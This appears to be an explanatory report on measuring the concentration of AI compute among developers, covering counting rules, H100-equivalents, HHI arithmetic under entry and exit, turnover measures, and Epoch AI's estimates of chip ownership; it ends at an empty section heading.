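# Measuring the Concentration of AI Compute Among Developers, Including Entry and Exit

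## What AI compute concentration means and how it is calculated

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that organisations use to research, train and run AI models. Its concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold or use most of it. Economists have long measured market concentration with indices that turn a list of shares into one number, and the same arithmetic works on shares of chips. AI policy researchers care about concentration because the most capable models take a great many chips to build, so if a few organisations have nearly all the chips, only they can build such models.

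Concentration is easy to calculate from a list of developers' shares, but the shares are hard to determine because developers enter and leave the field, some merge, and several run their models in data centers that belong to someone else. Two analysts can count the same chips and get different shares if they use different *counting rules*. A counting rule specifies which developers to include, how to assign compute to them, and what happens to a developer's compute when it leaves. *Entry* and *exit* here mean joining or leaving the counted set in any way, including by growing past a cut-off or shrinking below it.

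### Development, provision and control

Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three meanings of the term. Development is concentrated when a handful of companies or governments produce most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated when only a few companies host the models and sell access to them. Provision may be broad even where development is narrow, because a developer can license a model to many hosts. Control over what AI systems do can range from a single government commanding every major system to billions of users who each set their own tasks. Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated, that provision was probably consolidating as well, and that control remained diffuse.

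A commenter objected that these are linked, because whoever develops and hosts the models can cut everyone else off and therefore also controls them. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, yet customers run more or less what they like because Amazon depends on their payments. Barnett argued that contracts and law could bind AI hosts in the same way, but granted that an observer might misjudge who is really in control, for instance where a government could nationalise the companies at will. Who is right depends on whether a developer could do without its customers, which seems likelier for a company with very capable AI of its own than for one that rents out servers. Figures on development alone cannot show whether it could.

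This section concerns the concentration of AI development. Barnett suggests measuring it by compute, revenue or research breakthroughs, and compute has the advantage of a common physical unit. A *developer* is an organisation, or a division of one, that trains its own general AI models, so Google DeepMind is a developer within Google. A *frontier developer* is one whose models or compute are among the largest or most capable at a given date, though the cut-off varies between studies. The research group Epoch AI would in principle count the developers with the most compute and also those with less compute but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese labs. At its launch in 2026, however, the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) covered five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta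 Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

### Compute and the H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a raw count to be a useful measure of compute. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), which compares a chip with the H100, a widely used Nvidia data center chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which AI models tolerate well. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so a million of them equal about 656,000 H100e.

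These are theoretical peak speeds, and real programs run slower, by amounts that depend on memory, networking and software. An error that affects every chip by the same proportion cancels out when capacities are converted to shares, but overstating one maker's chips more than another's distorts the shares, because developers buy and rent from different makers.

Companies often disclose their electric power rather than their chips, but power is a less precise measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2 chips supplies about 754 H100e, compared with about 977 for the mix of Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also uses. Calculating shares from megawatts would therefore overstate the compute share of a developer that relies heavily on Trainium2.

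Developers use this capacity for training, research and inference. *Training* sets a model's internal parameters by passing large amounts of data through it. *Research* covers experiments and trial runs, many of which fail. *Inference* is running a trained model to serve users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used more of its compute for research and training than for inference in 2024, and divided it roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Most of the 2024 research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

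Much of a developer's compute, then, is not used to train released models. Some analysts count the models above a *training compute threshold*, a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training, but this captures only part of a developer's compute. Total compute is also an imperfect measure, because a developer with a very popular product needs many chips to serve its users and may have no more left for research than a smaller rival. Shares of research and training compute would better indicate who can build the next model, but developers rarely disclose even which chips they have.

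### Owning a chip, renting it, and running someone else's model on it

Several firms can have a claim on one chip. The owner bought it, while a renter pays a cloud company to use it and decides what runs on it. The largest owners of data centers are the *hyperscalers*: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and usually Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent it from the hyperscalers and from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Google DeepMind, a division of a larger company, gets an allocation from Google, while the rest of Google's fleet goes to outside customers and to uses such as advertising. Epoch AI tries to leave out the chips that serve the core business, but concedes that it can't separate them precisely.

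Compute is hard to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, as Microsoft does when it sells access to OpenAI's models. This compute arguably belongs in OpenAI's total because it generates revenue from OpenAI's work, as OpenAI's own inference does. But OpenAI earns much less from it and may be unable to move those chips to research.

Epoch AI decides whether to count the chips on which cloud companies serve a developer's models by looking at who pays for the chips and who records the revenue. Anthropic pays for these chips and records all of the revenue, so Epoch AI does not try to exclude them from Anthropic's compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from the equivalent Microsoft products and paid for none of the chips, so Epoch AI tries to exclude them. Epoch AI estimates that this choice may change either developer's figure by around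 10 to 25%. The rule is defensible, but it treats similar chips differently, which accounts for part of any measured gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also depends on contracts that can change. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's hosting.

### Three ways to summarise a list of shares

Take an invented market in which four developers use 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all compute.

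The *concentration ratio* (CRk) is the combined share of the k largest firms. Here CR1 is 40%, CR2 is 70%, CR3 is 90% and CR4 is 100%. An analyst can calculate it without data on small firms if total compute is known. Its weakness is that it does not reflect how the top k firms divide their combined share, so four developers with 25% each also have a CR4 of 100%.

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

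40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. With shares in percentages, it runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. In a market with an index of 3,000, a leader with 40% of the compute accounts for more than half of the index. With shares written as fractions, the same index is 0.30, which means there is a 30% chance that two units of compute picked at random are used by the same developer.

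The *effective number of developers* is 10,000 divided by the HHI, in this case 3.3. The market has four developers, but it is as concentrated as one with 3.3 developers of equal size.

A high HHI can come from having few firms or from having unequal ones, and an identity separates the two. With N firms and shares as fractions,

HHI = 1/N + N × (variance of the shares)

This is because each share equals the average share, 1/N, plus a deviation from it. The sum of the squared shares is therefore N × (1/N)², or 1/N, plus the sum of the squared deviations. The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. The variance is the average squared deviation, so the sum of the squared deviations is N times the variance.

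In the invented market, the deviations from 0.25 are 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Their squares add up to 0.05, and adding 0.25 gives 0.30 again. On the usual scale, 2,500 points come from having only four developers and 500 from their unequal shares. A market of ten developers, one with 52.4% and the other nine with about 5.3% each, has the same HHI, but mostly because the shares are unequal.

| Market | CR1 | CR4 | HHI | Effective number | Points from few firms (1/N) | Points from inequality |
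|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal developers | 25% | 100% | 2,500 | 4.0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40% | 100% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 2,500 | 500 |
| One at 52.4%, nine at about 5.3% | 52.4% | 68% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ten-developer market is by far the least concentrated by CR4, the most concentrated by CR1, and tied with the 40-30-20-10 market by HHI.

These calculations treat the shares as known, but for AI compute they are estimates with wide margins of error. If the leader's 40 units could be anything from 30 to 50, and the other three figures are right, the HHI lies between about 2,840 and 3,220, and the effective number between 3.5 and 3.1. A year-to-year change smaller than these ranges could be entirely due to estimation error.

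### The denominator

A developer's share depends on the *denominator*, the total it is measured against. Suppose the same four developers use 60% of the world's AI compute and thousands of small users use the other 40%. Measured against the four developers' combined compute, the HHI is 3,000. Measured against the world total, the four shares are 24%, 18%, 12% and 6%, and the HHI is about 1,080. If the four then grow to 80% of the world total without changing their relative sizes, the HHI for the four stays at 3,000 while the world HHI rises to about 1,920.

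The choice matters because Epoch AI finds that the frontier labs do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Using a world total also means accounting for users nobody has listed. If the unlisted 40% in the example belonged to a single firm, the HHI would be 2,680 instead of 1,080.

Concentration can differ just as much between ownership and use. If two cloud companies each own half of the chips and rent them all to the four developers, concentration is 5,000 by ownership and 3,000 by use.

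### Where the official thresholds apply

The usual standard for judging whether an HHI is high is the Merger Guidelines, which the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use to review mergers. The 2023 edition treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the market above that threshold and raises the index by more than 100. The 2010 edition was more lenient. It classed markets between 1,500 and 2,500 as moderately concentrated and those above 2,500 as highly concentrated, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, and its presumption required a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of four equal-sized firms has an HHI of 2,500, while the new threshold of 1,800 is equivalent to about five and a half equal-sized firms.

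The 2023 Merger Guidelines still appear to be in force in late 2026. In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff to keep using them until the agencies adopt revisions (Ferguson, 2025, *Merger Guidelines*). The FTC has since relied on them in a court complaint against the maker of Loctite adhesives over its plan to buy the rival brand Liquid Nails. A federal judge blocked the purchase on 14 August 2026 (FTC, 2026). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), on the third quarter of 2026, treats the 2023 edition as current. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), dated 24 November, covers new merger-review procedures at both agencies and mentions no new guidelines among the changes.

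The agencies wrote these bands for shares of a defined market, normally shares of sales. In the adhesives case, the FTC separated construction adhesives sold in retail stores from those sold by bulk delivery before it looked at the brands' shares. Stocks of AI chips don't correspond to a defined market. Chips are an input, developers use many of them for research that has no customers, and no court has had to decide which chips compete with each other. An HHI of 3,000 for compute is high, since it is equivalent to only 3.3 developers with equal shares, but it does not carry the presumption of harm that the same figure would carry for adhesives.

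Because of the 1/N term, the HHI of five developers can never be below 2,000. The five in Epoch AI's dataset would therefore count as "highly concentrated" on the 2023 scale even if they all had the same compute. On the 2010 scale, they could fall above or below the "highly concentrated" threshold, depending on their shares.

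## What an entry or exit does to a concentration index

When a developer leaves the field, fewer remain, but whether the HHI rises, and by how much, depends on where the departing developer's compute goes. Call the developers in the 40/30/20/10 market A, B, C and D, and suppose that D, the smallest, shuts down. The HHI before the closure is 3,000.

| Where D's 10% goes | New shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
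| To many small users outside the group, who stay in the denominator | 40, 30, 20 | 2,900 |
| To C | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 |
| To A, B and C in proportion to their size | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 | 3,580 |
| To A | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |

The same closure can lower the index by 100 points or raise it by 800. All four outcomes are plausible for AI chips, because when a developer that rents its compute closes, the cloud company that owns the chips may lease them to thousands of small customers or to a single rival. The proportional case also applies if D's chips go out of service, because total compute then shrinks by a tenth and the survivors' shares all grow by the same factor.

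### Exit and merger formulas

If a developer with share s exits and its compute passes to small users outside the group, its squared share drops out of the sum and the index falls from H to H − s². Shares here are fractions of the total.

If the survivors gain in proportion, their old shares add up to only 1 − s, so each must be divided by 1 − s to make the new shares add up to 1. Squaring the shares squares that divisor too:

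new index = (H − s²) / (1 − s)²

For D this is (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.81, or 0.358.

If a single rival with share a takes over the leaver's entire share s, the rival's squared share grows from a² to (a + s)², which is a² + 2as + s². The index also loses the leaver's own s², so it rises by 2as. When A takes over D's compute, the index rises by 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 800 points on the 10,000-point scale.

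A merger between firms with shares a and b likewise raises the index by 2ab. The HHI is therefore the same whether A buys D or D collapses and A leases its chips. Mergers between large firms raise it far more. If A and B merged, it would go from 3,000 to 5,400. According to the Congressional Research Service, the current US merger thresholds catch "7-to-6" mergers, in which two of seven roughly equal firms combine. Seven equal firms have an HHI of 1,429, and a merger of two adds 408 points, which takes the market just past the 1,800 threshold. If two of eight equal firms merge, the index reaches only 1,563.

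Concentration ratios can miss an entry or exit. Du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, tested 18 measures on invented markets, using criteria that Hannah and Kay proposed in 1977. One criterion is that a merger must raise measured concentration. When the two smallest firms merge in a 35/30/20/10/5 market, the HHI rises from 2,650 to 2,750, but the top three firms' combined share stays at 85%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, falls from 0.32 to 0.175 because the remaining firms are closer in size.

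The choice of index has changed conclusions about real industries. Du Pisanie recounts a dispute among economists over South African manufacturing. Fourie and Smit used the Gini coefficient and found that concentration tended to rise between 1972 and 1982. Leach reworked the figures for 1972 to 1985 with the Rosenbluth index, which weights firms by rank, and found a downward trend.

The HHI meets all of Hannah and Kay's criteria, but small firms barely affect it. If ten developers with 1% each held D's 10%, the HHI would be 2,910. Merging all ten into one would raise it by only 90 points, although the number of developers would fall from 13 to 4. *The Anatomy of Concentration* (Ahern, Kong and Yan, 2024) argues that the index gives too much weight to how evenly firms share a market and too little to how many there are, and that this imbalance accounts for the widely cited evidence of rising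 employment concentration within industries.

### When an entrant raises concentration and a leaver lowers it

An entrant that takes share e, with the incumbents shrinking in proportion, scales every old share by 1 − e and adds its own square:

new index = (1 − e)²H + e²

Proportional shrinkage is a reasonable assumption when the newcomer installs new chips and the incumbents keep theirs, since the larger total reduces every old share by the same factor. Under this assumption, an entrant with 10% would lower the HHI of the 40/30/20/10 market from 3,000 to 2,530. If the newcomer instead took over chips that an incumbent had been renting, taking 10 points from A would lower the index to 2,400, while taking D's whole 10% would leave it at 3,000.

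A large enough entrant raises the HHI. The cut-off is the same as for the opposite case, an exit that lowers it. A proportional exit raises the index if

(H − s²) / (1 − s)² > H

Multiplying out gives H − s² > H − 2Hs + Hs², which simplifies to 2H > s(1 + H), or

s < 2H / (1 + H)

In the 40/30/20/10 market the cut-off is 0.6/1.3, about 46%. All four developers are below it, so the exit of any one of them would raise the index. A's exit would raise it to 3,889. In a 70/10/10/10 market the HHI is 5,200 and the cut-off is 68%, so the leader's exit would lower the index, to 3,333 with three equal developers remaining. The effect of losing the largest firm can differ in direction even between markets with the same HHI. A market with one developer at 50% and five at 10% has an HHI of 3,000, the same as the 40/30/20/10 market, but its leader's exit would lower the index to 2,000.

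A leader's exit leaves fewer firms, which raises the index, but the remaining firms can be more equal in size, which lowers it. In the 70/10/10/10 market, the part of the index due to the number of firms rises from 2,500 to 3,333 points, but the 2,700 points due to inequality disappear.

*Dynamics of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index under New Market Entries* (Naldi and Flamini, 2018) calculates the sales at which a newcomer raises or lowers the HHI, in both growing and stagnant markets, and the lowest HHI that entry can produce. If the incumbents' shares shrink proportionally, this minimum is H/(1 + H), where H is the HHI before entry, and it occurs when the newcomer's share is also H/(1 + H). A single entrant can therefore raise the effective number of developers, 1/H, by at most one. In the 40/30/20/10 market, an entrant with a 23% share produces this maximum increase, from 3.3 to 4.3.

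Hannah and Kay required only that an entrant smaller than the average incumbent lower measured concentration. The HHI always meets this criterion. With N firms, the HHI is at least 1/N, so the cut-off share below which an entrant lowers it is at least 2/(N + 1). That is more than the average share of 1/N whenever there are two or more firms. Many larger entrants also lower the HHI. In one of du Pisanie's examples, the HHI falls when a conglomerate enters the 35/30/20/10/5 market and takes 32%, well above the average share of 20%.

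### Splitting a change into survivors, entrants and leavers

Over a year or more, several of these events happen together, and an analyst may want to know how much each contributed to the change in the index. Suppose D closes, A takes over all of its chips, and a new developer, E, then installs enough new chips to hold 20% of the total. A, B, C and E now hold 40%, 24%, 16% and 20%, and the HHI has fallen from 3,000 to 2,832.

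The simplest method adds up the change in squared shares separately for continuing firms, entrants and leavers. The continuing firms' squares fall by 468 points, E adds 400 and D's departure removes 100, for a total of −168. The total is correct, but the breakdown is a badly misleading account of causes. Because every square is positive, entrants always appear to raise concentration and leavers always appear to lower it, whatever their size. The effects of entry and exit on other firms' shares, here A's gain from D and everyone's dilution by E, are counted under the continuing firms.

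Economists who study productivity have faced a similar problem. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) divide growth in average productivity into contributions from surviving, entering and exiting firms. They compare entering firms with survivors at the end of the period and exiting firms with survivors at the start. The survivors' contribution is the growth that would have occurred without entry or exit.

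The choice of benchmark made a large difference in Slovenian manufacturing, where labour productivity grew by about 50 log points between 1995 and 2000. An older method by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributed 9.9 of these points to entrants, because it compared them with average productivity in 1995 and so included growth that all firms shared. Melitz and Polanec found a contribution of −2.3, since the entrants were less productive than the survivors in 2000.

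The choice of benchmarks carries over to the HHI, but the weights differ. A group's contribution to average productivity is proportional to its share, whereas its contribution to the HHI is proportional to its share squared. Bighelli, di Mauro and colleagues (2021), in *European Firm Concentration and Aggregate Productivity*, use this property to build a European HHI from national ones, because confidentiality rules prevented them from pooling the firms' records. Applied to survivors and entrants, it gives

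H₂ = (1 − e)²S₂ + e² × (the entrants' own HHI)

where H₂ is the full index at the end, e is the entrants' combined share and S₂ is the survivors' HHI measured among themselves. The same holds at the start, with leavers in place of entrants. The change then splits into three parts:

H₂ − H₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + (H₂ − S₂) + (S₁ − H₁)

These are the changes due to survivors, entry and exit. In the example, S₁ is 3,580 and S₂ is 3,800.

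| Method | Continuing firms | Entry | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared shares sorted by group | −468 | +400 | −100 | −168 |
| Survivors as the benchmark | +220 | −968 | +580 | −168 |
| Survivors as the benchmark, with D's chips traced to A | 0 | −968 | +800 | −168 |

The survivor benchmark reverses all three signs and gives much more sensible results, but it still attributes to the continuing firms 220 points that come from D's exit. It assumes that the remaining firms absorb a departing firm's compute in proportion to their shares, so when A takes over all of it, the excess looks like A outgrowing B and C. Productivity is less prone to this problem because a factory's measured productivity does not rise automatically when a rival closes, as a developer's share does. Separating inherited share from growth therefore requires knowing who took over the chips, which lists of shares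 at two dates cannot show.

### Which developers to follow

Many comparisons over time cover only a list of developers, and the rule for making the list can change the direction of the trend. A *fixed cohort* consists of the same named developers, whatever happens to them. A *survivor list* includes only those present at both dates. A *refilled list* takes the k largest at each date, whoever they are. These are the results for the events in the example:

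| List | Denominator | HHI before | HHI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | Whole market | 3,000 | 2,832 | −168 |
| Fixed cohort (A, B, C, D) | Whole market | 3,000 | 2,432 | −568 |
| Fixed cohort (A, B, C, D) | Cohort's own total | 3,000 | 3,800 | +800 |
| Survivors (A, B, C) | Survivors' own total | 3,580 | 3,800 | +220 |
| Three largest, refilled | Their own total | 3,580 | 3,651 | +71 |

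A fixed cohort can lose members but never adds entrants. If shares are calculated from the cohort's own total, its HHI tends to overstate concentration as newcomers grow. Using the whole market's total instead understates concentration, because the HHI omits the newcomers' squared shares. A cohort of the largest firms at the start is also biased, because some of them were probably at a temporary peak. The current top k firms have the largest combined share of any k firms, so a list updated to the current top k always has a concentration ratio at least as high as that of a fixed cohort of the same size.

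Lists of surviving firms leave out those that failed, even from earlier figures. If D closed and the others gained in proportion to their existing shares, the market's HHI would rise by 580 points, but the survivors' HHI would be 3,580 both before and after. The survivors' combined market share would rise from 90% to 100%, which could look like a successful group outperforming its competitors.

A refilled list always has k members because the next largest developer replaces any that leaves. The list can therefore look stable while the number of developers outside it collapses. It is a good way to track how much the current leaders hold, but not how many competitors they have.

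Mazzucato and Tancioni (2005), in *Indices that capture creative destruction*, chose ten named firms in each of the US car and personal computer industries so that changes in the number of firms would not affect their measure of how market shares moved. They argue that small firms have too little share to matter much. Each industry had nearly 300 firms after its first 15 years, and most soon disappeared. Only a third of the car makers started in the previous 22 years were still in business in 1926. A ten-firm list can describe competition among the leaders, but it does not show this shakeout.

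Changes in a dataset's coverage can have the same effect as entry. Bighelli and colleagues warn that measured concentration shifts when the set of sampled firms does. A dataset of five equal developers, for example, has an HHI of 2,000. If its compilers add an existing developer that accounts for 10% of the new total, the HHI falls to 1,720, crossing below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, without any change in who uses which chips. Compilers can avoid this false trend by estimating the added developer's compute for earlier years as well.

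### Turnover behind a steady index

The HHI depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it is unaffected by which firms hold them. If four new developers replaced A, B, C and D and took 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI would stay at 3,000. The instability index from Hymer and Pashigian (1962), in *Turnover of firms as a measure of market behavior*, picks up such changes. It adds up the absolute changes in all firms' shares:

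I = Σ |share now − share before|

The sum of the absolute changes in firms' shares runs from 0, when no share changes, to 200 percentage points, when new firms replace all the old ones. Half of this sum is the portion of the market that moved between firms. In the example with D's exit and E's entry, B loses 6 points, C loses 4, D loses 10 and E gains 20, so the sum is 40 and 20% of the market moved. For compute, this need not mean that any chips moved, because a developer that grows more slowly than the total also loses share. Measures of rank turnover record only changes of position, so they would not show that B lost a fifth of its share while remaining second.

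Papadogonas and Droucopoulos (2006), in *Market share mobility in Greek manufacturing industry*, use a similar measure that sums the squared changes, and an identity by the economist Cable that links it to the HHI. It follows from expanding the square:

Σ (s₂ − s₁)² = H₂ − H₁ + 2(H₁ − Σ s₁s₂)

The sum of products, Σ s₁s₂, is large when the same firms keep the largest shares and zero when none of the original firms remains. If the HHI is steady, the first two terms cancel, but turnover can still range from zero to 2H₁.

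In the fifth of Greek industries with the most turnover, the average HHI rose only from 3,320 to 3,440 between 1989 and 1992, yet the correlation between firms' shares in the two years was 0.47. In the fifth with the least turnover, the correlation was 0.94 and the HHI was also nearly flat. British data from 1979 to 1986 show the same pattern. Davies and Geroski (2000), in *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, found that concentration was usually fairly stable despite considerable shifts in shares, and that changes in surviving firms' shares influenced it most. But they studied over 200 leading firms, and entry and exit probably matter more in a young industry.

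Entry rates are a poor substitute for measures of turnover. In personal computers, according to Mazzucato and Tancioni, entry was highest in the 1980s, when market shares were relatively stable. Shares were most unstable in the 1990s, after Intel's chips and Microsoft's Windows had broken IBM's control over innovation and firms that had entered earlier gained market share.

Recent studies therefore report both kinds of measure. Davies (2021) found that the average HHI of over 300 British industries rose from 1998 to 2011 and stayed high until 2018, while the largest firms became more likely to keep their rank. Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets*, found rising concentration and declining dynamism among market leaders in Europe between 2012 and 2021. The same team's *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* (2025),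 which covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, found that contestability was fairly stable overall, with some signs of decline.

Mazzucato and Tancioni consider an industry competitive even at a very high concentration ratio if the identity of its top four firms keeps changing. That is reasonable if the concern is incumbents growing complacent, but less reassuring if the concern is who can build the most capable AI models. If three developers have nearly all the compute in a given year, only those three can build such models that year, even if three others could the year before.

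Turnover measures are also more sensitive than the HHI to errors in the estimates. Suppose the true shares of A and B are 40% and 30% in both years, but the estimates are 42% and 28% in the first year and 38% and 32% in the second. The instability index is then 8 points, although the true shares have not changed. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel because the index ignores the sign of each change.

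## Who owns AI chips: estimates from chip sales

Nobody publishes a list of who owns the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, released in April 2026, estimates ownership from chipmakers' published revenue. A handful of customers account for much of that revenue.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI compute, reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number from this revenue, as described in the *Methodology* for its sales data. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts.

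For example, Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, brought in about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the first main Blackwell model, which implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the quarter's Blackwell sales total 660,000 to 840,000 H100e.

The one good check on this method comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, a net shortfall of roughly 0.9 million H100e, or 4 to 5% of the world total. That is close for a method that relies on reported prices, but the check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figure.

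The evidence is thinner for other makers. Google designs its TPUs and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It estimates the price from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a company disclosure about Trainium2, and for Huawei, on analysts' estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and the Trainium estimates are the least certain.

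Epoch AI has made large revisions to its estimates. Its *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that new assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying raised estimated TPU compute by 36% in January 2026. In March, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after a disclosure by Amazon. Two months earlier, it had been "relatively confident" that the number was above 2 million.

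### From chip counts to owners

Nvidia discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data lists these disclosures, and their categories vary. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50%, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia gave "slightly over 50%" for its top five customers, which include Meta. Since Epoch AI reads the earlier figure as excluding Meta, the two figures imply that the five companies' combined share fell.

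Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, and Meta, Amazon and Google for between 5.6% and 9.3% each. The research firm Omdia's estimates of chip purchases in 2024 imply similar shares. Epoch AI averages the two sets of shares, then divides by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. This puts Microsoft's share at 21%.

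Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta had still been buying 11% of Nvidia's data center products in 2025, the share of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI spending boom. Epoch AI considers this implausible and raises its estimate for Meta to about 13%. For Oracle, which analysts cover less, it uses 7 to 8%, based on Oracle's capital spending and the need to match Nvidia's totals.

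A last adjustment turns shares of revenue into shares of chips. Large buyers probably get a discount, so a dollar buys them more chips than it buys the average customer. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, they receive

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips per dollar as the average. With h at 50% and d between 5 and 10%, that is 3 to 6% more.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling: it repeatedly draws random chip volumes and customer shares from plausible ranges and recalculates each owner's holdings. The published figure is the median, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, two owners' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because an error in Nvidia's total sales shifts both estimates in the same direction.

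Epoch AI uses different methods for some owners. For SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, it counts the chips running in two data centers in Memphis, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For CoreWeave, it estimates about 850,000 H100e from the company's disclosures of chip numbers and electric power. It groups the rest as "Other", which includes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Dozens of smaller AI cloud companies probably own most of this, alongside businesses, research institutes and government-backed projects, but no full breakdown exists.

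### Five companies hold about 71%

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, and their share had fallen. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

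| Owner | Share of Nvidia data center revenue, 2024 | The same, 2025 | All AI chips held, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of about 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8% | 9% | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% | just over 1 million | 5% |

Google is a modest customer of Nvidia and still the largest owner, because about three quarters of its compute comes from its own TPUs.

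Epoch AI does not publish an HHI, but one can be calculated from these rounded holdings. The five hyperscalers contribute about 1,240 points, and CoreWeave and SpaceXAI add about 25. Other owners hold the remaining 22%. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of these others should be larger, and together they should add at most about 90 points. The world HHI for ownership is therefore about 1,270 to 1,360, equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners and well below the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for high concentration. Among the five hyperscalers alone, the HHI is about 2,440.

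Errors in the estimates affect the five companies' ranking more than their combined share. Epoch AI puts Google's TPUs at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e. Across that range, the combined share stays between 70 and 72%, while the lower HHI figure moves between about 1,160 and 1,330. Under the old Trainium2 estimate, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million H100e, almost level with Microsoft, but the combined share would have been 72% instead of 71%. Overcounting Trainium or TPU chips always inflates the total of one of the five.

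### Why Epoch AI also published "two-thirds"

When the dataset came out, an Epoch AI newsletter put the same five companies' share of the world's compute at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data describes, in its 15 April 2026 entry, an error that probably explains the gap. Epoch AI had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle but had not properly subtracted them from "Other". The double count inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

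Epoch AI does not link the two figures, but the arithmetic is consistent with a link. The five companies' 14.25 million H100e are 68% of 21 million and 71% of 20 million. Reducing the early 2024 figure of 63% by the same proportion gives 60%. Network World's article of 10 April, published before the correction, also gives "more than 60%". The launch announcement is dated 6 April but gives over 70%, so Epoch AI probably updated it later.

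The estimated rise is about the same in both versions, at 7 or 8 points. Comparing the newsletter's 60% with the corrected 71% would mix the two versions and overstate the rise as 11 points.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's ownership series still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, but its sales data were more recent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Worldwide, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the world's stock roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026. The five would now hold about 66% of that stock if they bought 60% of the new chips, or about 76% if they bought 80%.

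### How the counting rules affect the trend

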